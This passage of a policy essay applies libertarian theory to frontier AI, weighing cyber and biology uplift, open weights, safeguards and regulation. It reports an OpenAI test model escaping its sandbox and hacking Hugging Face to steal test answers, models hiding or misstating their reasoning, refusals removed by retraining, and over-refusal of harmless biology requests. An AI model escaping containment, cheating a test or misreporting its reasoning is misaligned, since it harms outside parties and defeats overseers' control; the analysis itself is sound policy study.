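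This is stronger evidence of uplift than a high test score, because earlier tools had apparently missed these flaws. Experts ran the tests, so it is less clear how much an unskilled person could achieve. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 sounds milder. The model equals or beats all of Anthropic's earlier models on the cyber tests the company reports, but Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The two companies may be describing different things, because a model can find new flaws by familiar methods without inventing a new kind of attack.

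Unreleased models have gone further. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), which the two companies published on 5 December 2026, reports that researchers at each company, while testing such models, independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used on the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone found them. The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" methods, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, though they had expected it to take several more years.

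The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the public faces no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports two official descriptions of the danger, both given on 2 December. The National Security Agency, which protects secret government networks, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions may be true, because a weakness can be serious without being urgent, but the public has too little information to judge.

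The discoveries show that AI can contribute to attacks that existing tools had not made possible. Cryptographers come to trust a system by trying for years to break it, and models helped find weaknesses that those attempts had not publicly revealed. The statement does not explain how the researchers and the models divided the work. It warns that American laboratories are not the only ones, so others may make the same discoveries and tell nobody.

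The death toll of a cyberattack is harder to estimate. A browser flaw kills nobody by itself, and most attackers want money or information. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, but how many would depend on the target, how long the failure lasted and whether the staff had a backup. None of these tests measured deaths or anything close to them.

### Defence and ordinary use

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, so one flaw can affect many of them. A computer checks each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found.

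Work of this kind used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. However, the new proofs do not guarantee that the software is safe. One, for example, establishes that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An attacker could still exploit a different kind of mistake, or trick an employee into giving away a password.

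Anthropic also gives selected defenders a version of its models with fewer restrictions. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how organisations in the company's Project Glasswing have used the models to secure critical software. Anthropic lets ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it blocks other risky cyber tasks. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

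Most people use these models for neither attack nor defence. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. This is only a rough measure of innocent use, because the safeguards also miss some dangerous requests. But it is consistent with the range of ordinary work that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes, which includes moving old software to new systems and designing electronic devices.

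Blocking dangerous requests also hinders people with good reasons to ask. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but continued to bar virology and toxicology. Turner (2026) recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished the job by hand.

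Defence is probably easier in computing than in biology. Once a programmer repairs a flaw, anyone can install the repair within minutes, although many people will put it off. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and nurses, and a pathogen keeps spreading in the meantime. So even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally at first, defenders may take much longer to benefit when the weapon is a disease.

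### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, ban users and change its rules overnight. A company that releases a model's weights loses these powers over it, because each user runs a separate copy. As of December 2026, the best open models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months, though the gap varies with the task. The Rundown AI reported that month that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent. Coding scores are only a rough guide to ability in biology, so open models may not reach a given level of danger on the schedule those scores suggest.

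Developers of closed models train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate classifiers that inspect the conversation. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the classifiers can matter. With them switched off, an early version rarely refused to help the testers evade biosecurity screening, while every version with the full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

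Anthropic's safeguards are also hard for outsiders to defeat. Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards on its June models and judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Neither kind of safeguard is dependable once someone has the weights, because he can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal and colleagues retrained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, in this way. The original model usually rejected openly malicious requests about a historical pandemic virus, while the retrained copy gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain it. The experiment had no group using only a search engine, so it shows that the refusals were easy to remove but not that the model added anything to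 public sources.

If open models stay some months behind closed ones, keeping a closed model safe mainly gives defenders time to repair software or prepare vaccines. After those months, anyone may be able to download an open model with similar abilities, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

### From a higher chance to a catastrophe

The evidence that frontier models make people more able to do harm is strongest in cybersecurity, where models have found flaws that people had missed. In biology, AI clearly helps novices answer questions, but its effect on what they can do in a laboratory was small or uncertain in 2025 and may have grown since. This evidence doesn't establish the probability of a catastrophe, which Nozick's formula for risk requires.

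A trial can estimate how much AI multiplies someone's chance of success, but not what that chance would be without AI. Suppose the true multiplier is 1.4, as in the pooled estimate from 2025. If an attack's chance of success without AI is 1 in 1,000, AI raises it to 1.4 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 10, AI raises it to 1.4 in 10, which adds a hundred times as much risk. AI could also lead more people to try, and no experiment with volunteers can measure that.

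Small trials are also likely to miss unusual people. If one novice in 1,000 could make a weapon with AI but not without it, the chance that a group of 77 would include at least one such person is 1 − 0.999^77, or about 7 per cent. More than a billion people use AI, and if the same proportion held among them, a million could make a weapon this way. Almost all of them would not want to, but the danger would depend on the few who did. A trial that recruits students through university advertisements cannot show how many there are.

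A record without disasters is not much more informative. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 50 per cent every year, four years in a row without one would still happen one time in 16. The models of those years were also weaker than today's, so the record is an even poorer guide to the years ahead.

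## Are frontier AI models more like weapons or like general-purpose tools?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so people who argue about AI regulation often rely on comparisons. If a frontier model is like an atomic bomb, the state should decide who may have one. If it is like electricity, almost anyone should be allowed to have it, and the law should punish the few who use it to hurt people.

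### Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for treating AI like a weapon. They think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger to national security. They compare AI instead with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can also kill on a huge scale. One of their examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. They think a similar group guided by AI could do far more damage, especially with a pathogen, which multiplies by itself.

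They would limit access to a dual-use technology only if it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could become catastrophic. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider limits debatable. If it helps defenders more, they would let it spread freely. They think AI meets both conditions for limiting access in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They say the same about attacks on power grids and water systems, where software may go unpatched for years because operators cannot switch the equipment off. They concede that programs with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, are easier to defend.

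Hendrycks and colleagues propose non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies would block dangerous requests from the public but allow them from virologists whose identities they had checked. None of these measures would ban the models themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year. They suggest instead presuming a developer partly responsible if its model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

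In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith grants that it made little sense to call AI a weapon when it was only a chatbot, because a chatbot could teach or persuade people but could not carry out an attack. He argues that an AI agent might carry one out. He imagines a teenager, enraged by a romantic rejection, who gets round an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a lethal form of Covid with a long incubation period, find a laboratory to make it, and have a sample sent to his home.

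Smith asks why the law doesn't treat such agents like guns or tanks. One answer is that they are also like cars. A driver can murder people by steering into a crowd, but the public may own cars because restricting them like guns would devastate the economy. But few people saw airliners as weapons before September 2001, and Smith suspects the real reason the law treats agents differently from guns is likewise that nobody has yet used one for mass murder.

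Smith's comparisons support regulation better than a ban. Drivers need a licence and usually insurance. He says that Americans may not own a tank with a working main gun, but federal law lets people register one where their state allows it. Eric's plan also depends on a laboratory willing to make the virus and post it to a teenager. Regulating laboratories could stop him without restricting anyone's use of AI.

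### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the barriers in places like that laboratory. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades while people remained in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask AI to search public profiles, choose a target and write a friendly email. A salesman might ask for the same things, and a model given only these requests can't refuse the criminal without also refusing the salesman. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who or what wrote the email. They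 would screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. They say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online.

The email example favours their case because almost everyone has an innocent use for persuasive writing, while far fewer people need help making a virus deadlier. Their comparison with the internet also depends on the assumption that AI adds little to what people can find online. The 2025 laboratory trial supports that assumption better than the written biology tests do.

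Narayanan and Kapoor also think non-proliferation would fail in practice. Many organisations know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals ignore licensing rules. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the same two authors and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects on grounds of liberty to restricting AI companies that are not directly responsible for the harm and to cutting off the public in order to stop a few criminals. Nozick had a similar concern about preventive restraint. The paper adds that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible only because bombs need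 a material that is hard to obtain. It argues that AI has no equivalent, so governments would end up controlling open weights, access to paid services and perhaps published research.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that AI needs chips, which only a few companies can make. This limits who can train a new frontier model, since training takes thousands of chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer, so once its weights are public, tracking chips is much less effective at controlling who uses it.

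Several other writers reject the nuclear comparison. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls a serious version of nonproliferation "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, predicts that AI security will look more like fraud prevention. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want policy to centre on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

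The two camps agree more than their comparisons suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues say that non-proliferation only provides time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two camps disagree mainly about how much time defenders would gain from restrictions and how much freedom people would lose.

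Resilience may appeal to libertarians because it leaves developers alone, but Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to fund it, by paying for defences at places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. A minimal state that may tax people for police could perhaps also tax them to protect hospitals from hackers, since both are protection against attack. Rothbard would object to both taxes, so on his view hospitals would have to buy their own protection.

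### Aim, purpose and decision

The libertarian tests for weapons are another way to judge the comparison. The works that propose them do not apply them to frontier models, so the results are inferences.

A frontier model easily passes the pinpointing test, because a programmer who repairs her own software with it harms nobody. It passes even if people could also use it to make things that fail, such as a contagious virus. Some computer attacks fail too, but not all. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, infected many thousands of other computers, but its creators designed it to sabotage only a particular type of equipment. NotPetya fails the test. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world and crippled a shipping company and a drug manufacturer.

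However, an agent that sometimes chooses its own targets resembles the Blocks' missile that lands at random, because even a peaceful user can't fully aim it.

Models also have many rightful uses, so we can't infer that someone who builds one has already decided to do wrong, although we might infer this about whoever built Bobby's bomb. The inference might hold for a model trained solely to design weapons, but even its builder might be a researcher working on defences.

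Nozick's further-decision principle gives a less uniform result for AI. It offers developers a defence against restrictions meant to prevent misuse, because misuse requires a person who decides to do wrong. How strong this defence is depends on who can use the model and how. The defence does not cover restrictions meant to prevent loss of control, in which the AI system itself does something that the people running it never wanted, without anyone having to decide to do wrong.

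### A model kept inside the company

If a company never releases a model, terrorists can use it only by stealing it or recruiting an employee. This greatly reduces the danger of misuse, but it may do little to prevent loss of control. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources say the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Employees and researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

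An incident in July 2026 supports that reply. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The model broke out of its test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. OpenAI had considered the environment highly isolated, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

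In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) mention similar attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and conclude that the law should cover development and testing as well as release. The attacks also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment.

When the risk is loss of control, an internal model is thus more like a leaking store of germs than a stable bomb. Nobody at OpenAI had to decide to attack Hugging Face, so Nozick's principle would not protect the company from rules about how it runs such tests. Licensing and inspection fit this case best. An inspector could check whether the test computers can reach the internet, much as she would check the seals in a virus laboratory, without judging anyone's intentions. The company could still develop and sell models.

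Some of the people Mills interviewed want companies to stop training new models. That demand is consistent with Nozick's principle if nobody can contain such a model and the danger is great enough. Anonymous employees' opinions are limited evidence of this, but only the companies have the test results. Just as Nozick let a protection firm forbid methods of justice whose reliability it could not judge, a state could forbid the riskiest tests until the company shows an inspector that it can contain the model. Nozick's principle of compensation would probably not require the public to replace the company's lost profits if the company could make money in safer ways, such as by selling its existing models.

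### A model offered through a monitored service

A company that sells access to a model on its own computers is like a shooting range that rents out machine guns. The customers choose what to aim at, but the owner can watch them and take the guns back. On libertarian principles, the company may turn away any customer because it owns the computers. It is harder to say whether a state may force the company to screen its customers.

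The service is misused only if a customer decides to do wrong, so the company can invoke the same principle as Nozick's engineer who publishes the plans of bank alarms. But unlike the engineer, a company that monitors its service may see that a customer is building a weapon. If it keeps helping him, it becomes an accomplice. Nozick held that an instigator can be fully responsible for a crime even if somebody else makes the final decision, and it would be natural to say the same about a knowing helper.

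This supports a duty to stop helping a customer whose purpose is clear, but does not by itself support a duty to look for such customers. Looking for them also burdens innocent customers, though checking a biologist's identity once is a small burden, and those who benefit from the check could pay for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose five layers of screening: filters on requests and answers, training models to refuse, mechanisms inside the model that interrupt dangerous reasoning, identity checks, and monitoring. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the layers failed independently, one attack in 100,000 would get past all of them. But an attacker who divides his project into innocent-looking questions may defeat every layer except the identity check, and then one attack in ten would succeed. Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical.

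Identity checks partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model lacks context. A university can confirm that a customer is a virologist without the model having to read her private messages. Such checks make the most sense for abilities that few people need. They would make much less sense for writing emails, because a salesman and a criminal may both have valid identity documents.

The best law for a monitored service would probably punish customers who use it for a harmful purpose, and require a licence only for the most dangerous biology. Strict licensing is less suited to cybersecurity, because so many people have software to defend. Willison argues that unequal access to the best models is already making software harder to secure.

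### Published weights

A developer who publishes weights has the strongest claim to be like the engineer with the alarm plans. The weights do no damage until someone misuses them, and the developer usually has a respectable aim, such as helping researchers or competing with a rival. In one respect his case is stronger than the engineer's, because millions of people may have honest uses for a model, while hardly anyone except burglars and security experts needs plans of bank alarms.

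In other ways, the comparison favours restriction. A bank can change its alarm soon after the plans appear, but protecting a population from a new virus may take months or years. A burglar who reads the plans must still break into the bank himself, while an agent built on published weights could carry out part of an attack. The developer also can't recall copies of the weights or see how people use them.

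These differences all concern the size and permanence of the harm, neither of which matters under Nozick's principle as he first stated it. That version would protect the developer even if the weights could help thousands of people make a plague. The weaker version might let a state require Bobby to lock his bomb away from thieves. It might also let the state forbid a developer to publish an exceptionally dangerous model, because publishing makes the weights available to anyone, including people who would misuse them.

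American lawmakers faced a similar choice after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The law that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. This narrower rule fits Nozick's views much better. Applied to AI, it would let the state punish a developer who supplied weights to a known terrorist, but not one who published them for everyone.

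In the United States, publishers of model weights might also claim a right of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include speech protections either way. Rothbard would probably have thought the question unimportant, because he held that all rights are property rights. In his view, a developer who owns the computer and the files would need no separate right to publish the files.

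Technology companies mostly oppose limits on open weights. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organised in July. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic had not signed by the end of the month. All four companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic competes with those models and had released none of its own.

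The case for publishing a model can depend heavily on an unknown probability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that publishing a certain model is worth $100 to each of 10 million people, or $1 billion in total. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, that benefit would offset 100 deaths. Suppose also that misuse could start a pandemic that kills a million people. A cost-benefit analysis would favour publication only if publication raised the chance of the pandemic by less than 100 / 1,000,000, or one in 10,000.

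Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk often vary by orders of magnitude, and they object to restricting people's freedom on such a weak basis. If one forecaster says one in 1,000 and another says one in 100,000, they reach opposite conclusions about the same model. However, mistakenly delaying a model does much less harm than mistakenly releasing a dangerous one, because the developer can still publish the weights after a delay but can't withdraw them after a release. This asymmetry supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one.

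If a state does restrict published weights, the most defensible technique is a ban on a narrow class of objects, as with smallpox. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose a red line at the level of an expert virologist. This would leave most open models alone, but it would achieve little if only one country adopted it. The best open models are Chinese, so an American ban on publication would restrict American developers while terrorists could still download a foreign model. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

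### An agent that needs no further human decision

Many headlines said that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue when it attacked Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagrees. He thinks the agent did what people had asked, but cheated. On either account, no human chose to attack the company.

A developer might reply that the agent's choice is the further decision Nozick had in mind. But Nozick wanted to protect people who might still choose well, not mechanisms already set in motion. Stopping an agent does not wrong it if it is only a mechanism, and if it has rights of its own, then the agent, not the company that profits from running it, is the one who can complain about being restrained.

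Some people may release a harmful agent on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator instructed it to cause harm. It accomplished nothing, but a more capable agent might succeed. Anyone who launches such an agent has already made the wrong decision, as Bobby would have if he had started a timer on his bomb. Others may therefore stop that person under every form of Nozick's principle except perhaps the strongest, under which they would have to wait if the person could still call the agent off.

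For accidents, the principle lets others forbid an agent once the risk is high enough, but it doesn't specify how high. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a figure from the Manhattan Project. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near that level. With 8 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 deaths on average. Even this low limit may therefore be too permissive, at least if somebody takes the risk more than once.

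Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe of this kind the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view, because the model misbehaved in a test before OpenAI released it, but the test itself harmed an outside company. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it, which would make early trials less informative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the broader claim that people can rely on controlling AI without also aligning it (making it pursue the goals they intend).

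How the law should regulate an AI agent depends on how much damage the agent could do. If a shopping agent orders the wrong sofa, its owner can pay for the return, so the law need only make him liable. If an agent can break into thousands of strangers' computers, its owner probably can't pay for the damage. It is then easier to justify requiring him to have a licence before running it, with limits on what it can reach and a reliable way to switch it off.

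Precautions against misuse can conflict with precautions against loss of control. A company that withholds its best model from criminals also withholds it from outside researchers who might notice that it is unsafe. Publishing the weights would let researchers examine the model, but if someone used a copy to run an agent that escaped control, the developer could not switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while being ready to change course if AI turns out to be harder to control than they expect.

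### Can one model be both a weapon and a tool?

The same copy of a model can help both a doctor and a poisoner. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that this makes non-proliferation much harder for AI than for nuclear technology, where a sharp line separates civil from military programmes. One might go further and say that the law cannot treat models as weapons at all, because it would also have to treat them as tools.

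Block and Block face a serious problem because they let a reasonable person decide whether an object is a weapon. Most people would say that a frontier model isn't one, so the Blocks' ban would never apply to it, no matter how dangerous it became.

Treating a general-purpose tool as a weapon also causes trouble, as the history of encryption shows. In the 1990s, the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The software was useful to criminals, but also to almost everyone else. The restrictions eventually fell, and encryption made online banking possible. The lesson for AI is limited, however, because encryption doesn't help anyone design a virus, and a frontier model might.

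Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, type and quantity. A law on AI could use similar criteria. The type would be a specific ability, such as expert virology, and the quantity might be the amount of computing power or the number of agents. Under such a law, a student would need no permission to ask one agent how a power station's software works, but someone who set 10,000 agents to search for flaws in the software of power stations he doesn't own would have to explain why.

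These criteria are harder to enforce for AI than for chemicals. A company can add computing power in minutes, and retraining can change what a model can do. An inspector can recognise a nerve-gas shell even when it is empty, but she cannot tell from a file of weights whether the model could help someone make a weapon. She would have to test the model, and test it again after each retraining.

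## May the state keep what it forbids to everyone else?

If a minimal state makes a citizen give up his bomb, he can fairly ask why the state may keep one. The same question applies to AI, because the inspectors who test models for dangerous abilities would usually work for a government, and some of the governments that want control over AI also own nuclear weapons.

Nozick's state has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, so he could not reply that a state is a special kind of owner. If none of Bobby's neighbours may keep an atomic bomb, they cannot give the state a right to keep one, however many of them there are.

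### One premise, two conclusions

The libertarian newspaper writer Vin Suprynowicz uses this kind of premise to defend private nuclear weapons. Watner summarises the argument from Suprynowicz's book *The Ballad of Carl Drega* (2002). Under the American Constitution, the federal government has only the powers that the people delegated to it. It has nuclear warheads, so Suprynowicz concludes that its right to them must have come from individual Americans. When a reader asked whether he advocated an unrestricted right to own weapons of mass destruction, he replied that he was only acknowledging a right that people already had.

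Rothbard reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that if a person may not use nuclear weapons to defend himself against a criminal, then a state at war certainly may not. He wanted people to press all states to disarm together "down to police levels", especially by giving up nuclear weapons, and he ranked this above every other political aim.

Both arguments assume that a state may do with atomic bombs only what individuals may do. Suprynowicz adds that the state may keep them, which implies that individuals may too, while Rothbard adds that individuals may never use them, which implies that the state may not either. The shared assumption doesn't favor either conclusion, so the choice between them depends on the added premises.

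Suprynowicz's addition is weak because he infers a right to the weapons from the fact that the government has them. By the same reasoning, since the American government used to conscript soldiers, every American would have a right to force his neighbours into an army, which no libertarian believes. Watner instead objects that a right resting on the Constitution could disappear if enough people voted to amend it, so he prefers to argue from property.

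Rothbard's addition rests on the pinpointing test, which is a stronger argument against using a bomb than against owning one. But this weakness helps Bobby more than it helps a state. A government keeps warheads so that other governments will believe it might kill their citizens, and Rothbard counted that threat as a crime in itself. Nozick's further-decision principle would not protect such a government either, because its plan to retaliate is a decision it has already made. On these principles, a state's arsenal is harder to defend than a stable bomb kept as a trophy.

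### Could the state simply be a safer owner?

A defender of the minimal state might say that everyone has the same right to keep dangerous things, provided they can keep them safely, and still expect unequal results. Two government laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Under this rule, they need no special right to do so if their seals and guards are good enough, but a private laboratory with equally good seals and guards should qualify too. Similarly, in Nozick's account of the state, everyone may stop others from using unreliable methods of justice, but only the strongest protection firm can enforce its opinion about which methods are unreliable.

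A government can also point to the locks, codes and two-person rules that protect its nuclear weapons, while Bobby keeps his weapon on a mantelpiece with no such safeguards. But governments have had serious accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

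Watner quotes a character in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), who says that in moral terms there is no state, only individuals, and that some man always controls the H-bombs. The claim about the bombs is almost literally true in the United States, where only the president can order a launch. American voters can replace a president, which they could never do with Bobby, but the people in the cities that the missiles would hit cannot vote in American elections.

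Even if every citizen consented to living near the arsenal, they could waive only their own claims, not those of children in a foreign city. The argument that the state can own such things safely is therefore much stronger for a smallpox laboratory, whose staff intend to hurt nobody, than for a nuclear deterrent.

### Would a free society need the bomb?

Rothbard wanted all states to disarm together, but he did not say how to deal with a state that cheats. His rule against threatening bystanders has no exception for a country whose enemy keeps its bombs. Such a country would have to disarm anyway, which some libertarians think would be suicidal.

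Lemennicier goes furthest. According to Mises Wire, he thinks the few nuclear states form a cartel that cannot last, because each member can gain by cheating and the bomb keeps getting cheaper. He welcomes this because, in his mathematical model, countries that can destroy one another have less reason to fight, and the frequency of nuclear war falls towards zero as the number of nuclear powers grows without limit. He puts the probability that anyone will use the weapons at less than 0.45 per cent.

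Mises Wire objects that Lemennicier considers only two futures, one with a few nuclear states and one with many, and leaves out disarmament. It adds that a "terror equilibrium" breaches the peace, because each side threatens to murder millions of civilians. This moral objection should persuade anyone who accepts Rothbard's rule. Lemennicier could answer that he wants fewer people to die, whatever anyone calls the result.

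His case is doubtful even on those terms. If 0.45 per cent is a yearly figure, the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon within fifty years is 1 − 0.9955^50, or about 20 per cent. The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war also grows quickly, from 36 with nine nuclear states to 17,955 with 190. The average risk of war per pair would have to fall about 500-fold to keep the total the same. Many of those pairs, such as Peru and Latvia, have nothing to fight about, but that is not because of nuclear weapons. Deterrence also cannot prevent accidents. If each state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental explosion every year, the chance of at least one explosion is about 0.9 per cent a year with nine states and 17 per cent with 190.

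Newhard asks what a society with no state would need to defend itself. Rothbard favoured guerrilla war, in which fighters can tell soldiers from civilians. Newhard replies that modern armies can find and kill guerrillas from miles up, and that an invader could blockade the territory until the fighters' families starved. Private firms would struggle to buy guided missiles, since the big arms makers would probably refuse to deal with them, but even 1940s-style atomic bombs could make up for not having the missiles. Murphy expects such firms to have no nuclear weapons, because they are poor tools for defence and expensive to insure. Newhard answers that customers would decide whether the extra protection was worth the price.

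That answer leaves out the people in the enemy's cities, who are not customers of any defence firm. It also does little to justify letting Bobby keep his bombs. At most, Newhard shows that a defence firm needs the weapons, and he wants the non-aggression principle "ruthlessly" enforced among the firm's own clients. If the firm kept its bombs and took Bobby's, it would look very much like a state. Rothbard defined a state partly by its near-monopoly of violence over a territory, and a firm with the only nuclear weapons in the area would be close to having one.

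### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic and the American military fought over a similar question of control. The company had supplied its AI model Claude for classified work since the Biden administration. The contract barred the military from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to control lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets with no human involved. The Trump administration accepted both limits when it expanded the deal in July 2025.

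Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Officials feared that Anthropic might make Claude stop working. They pointed to an executive who had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

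Two courts have ruled, under different laws, on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but does not let it forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The majority read a broader 2018 law to cover any supplier that might alter a product to deny its function, even with noble motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant saboteurs, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

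The second designation still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

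Judge Lin's distinction is close to the one a libertarian would draw. Anthropic may refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and the army may refuse to buy. The army may also insist that its suppliers keep Claude out of the systems they build for it, just as a restaurant may tell its baker to leave out nuts. But Hegseth also threatened to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A state goes beyond acting as a customer when it forbids other people to trade with a company that has wronged nobody.

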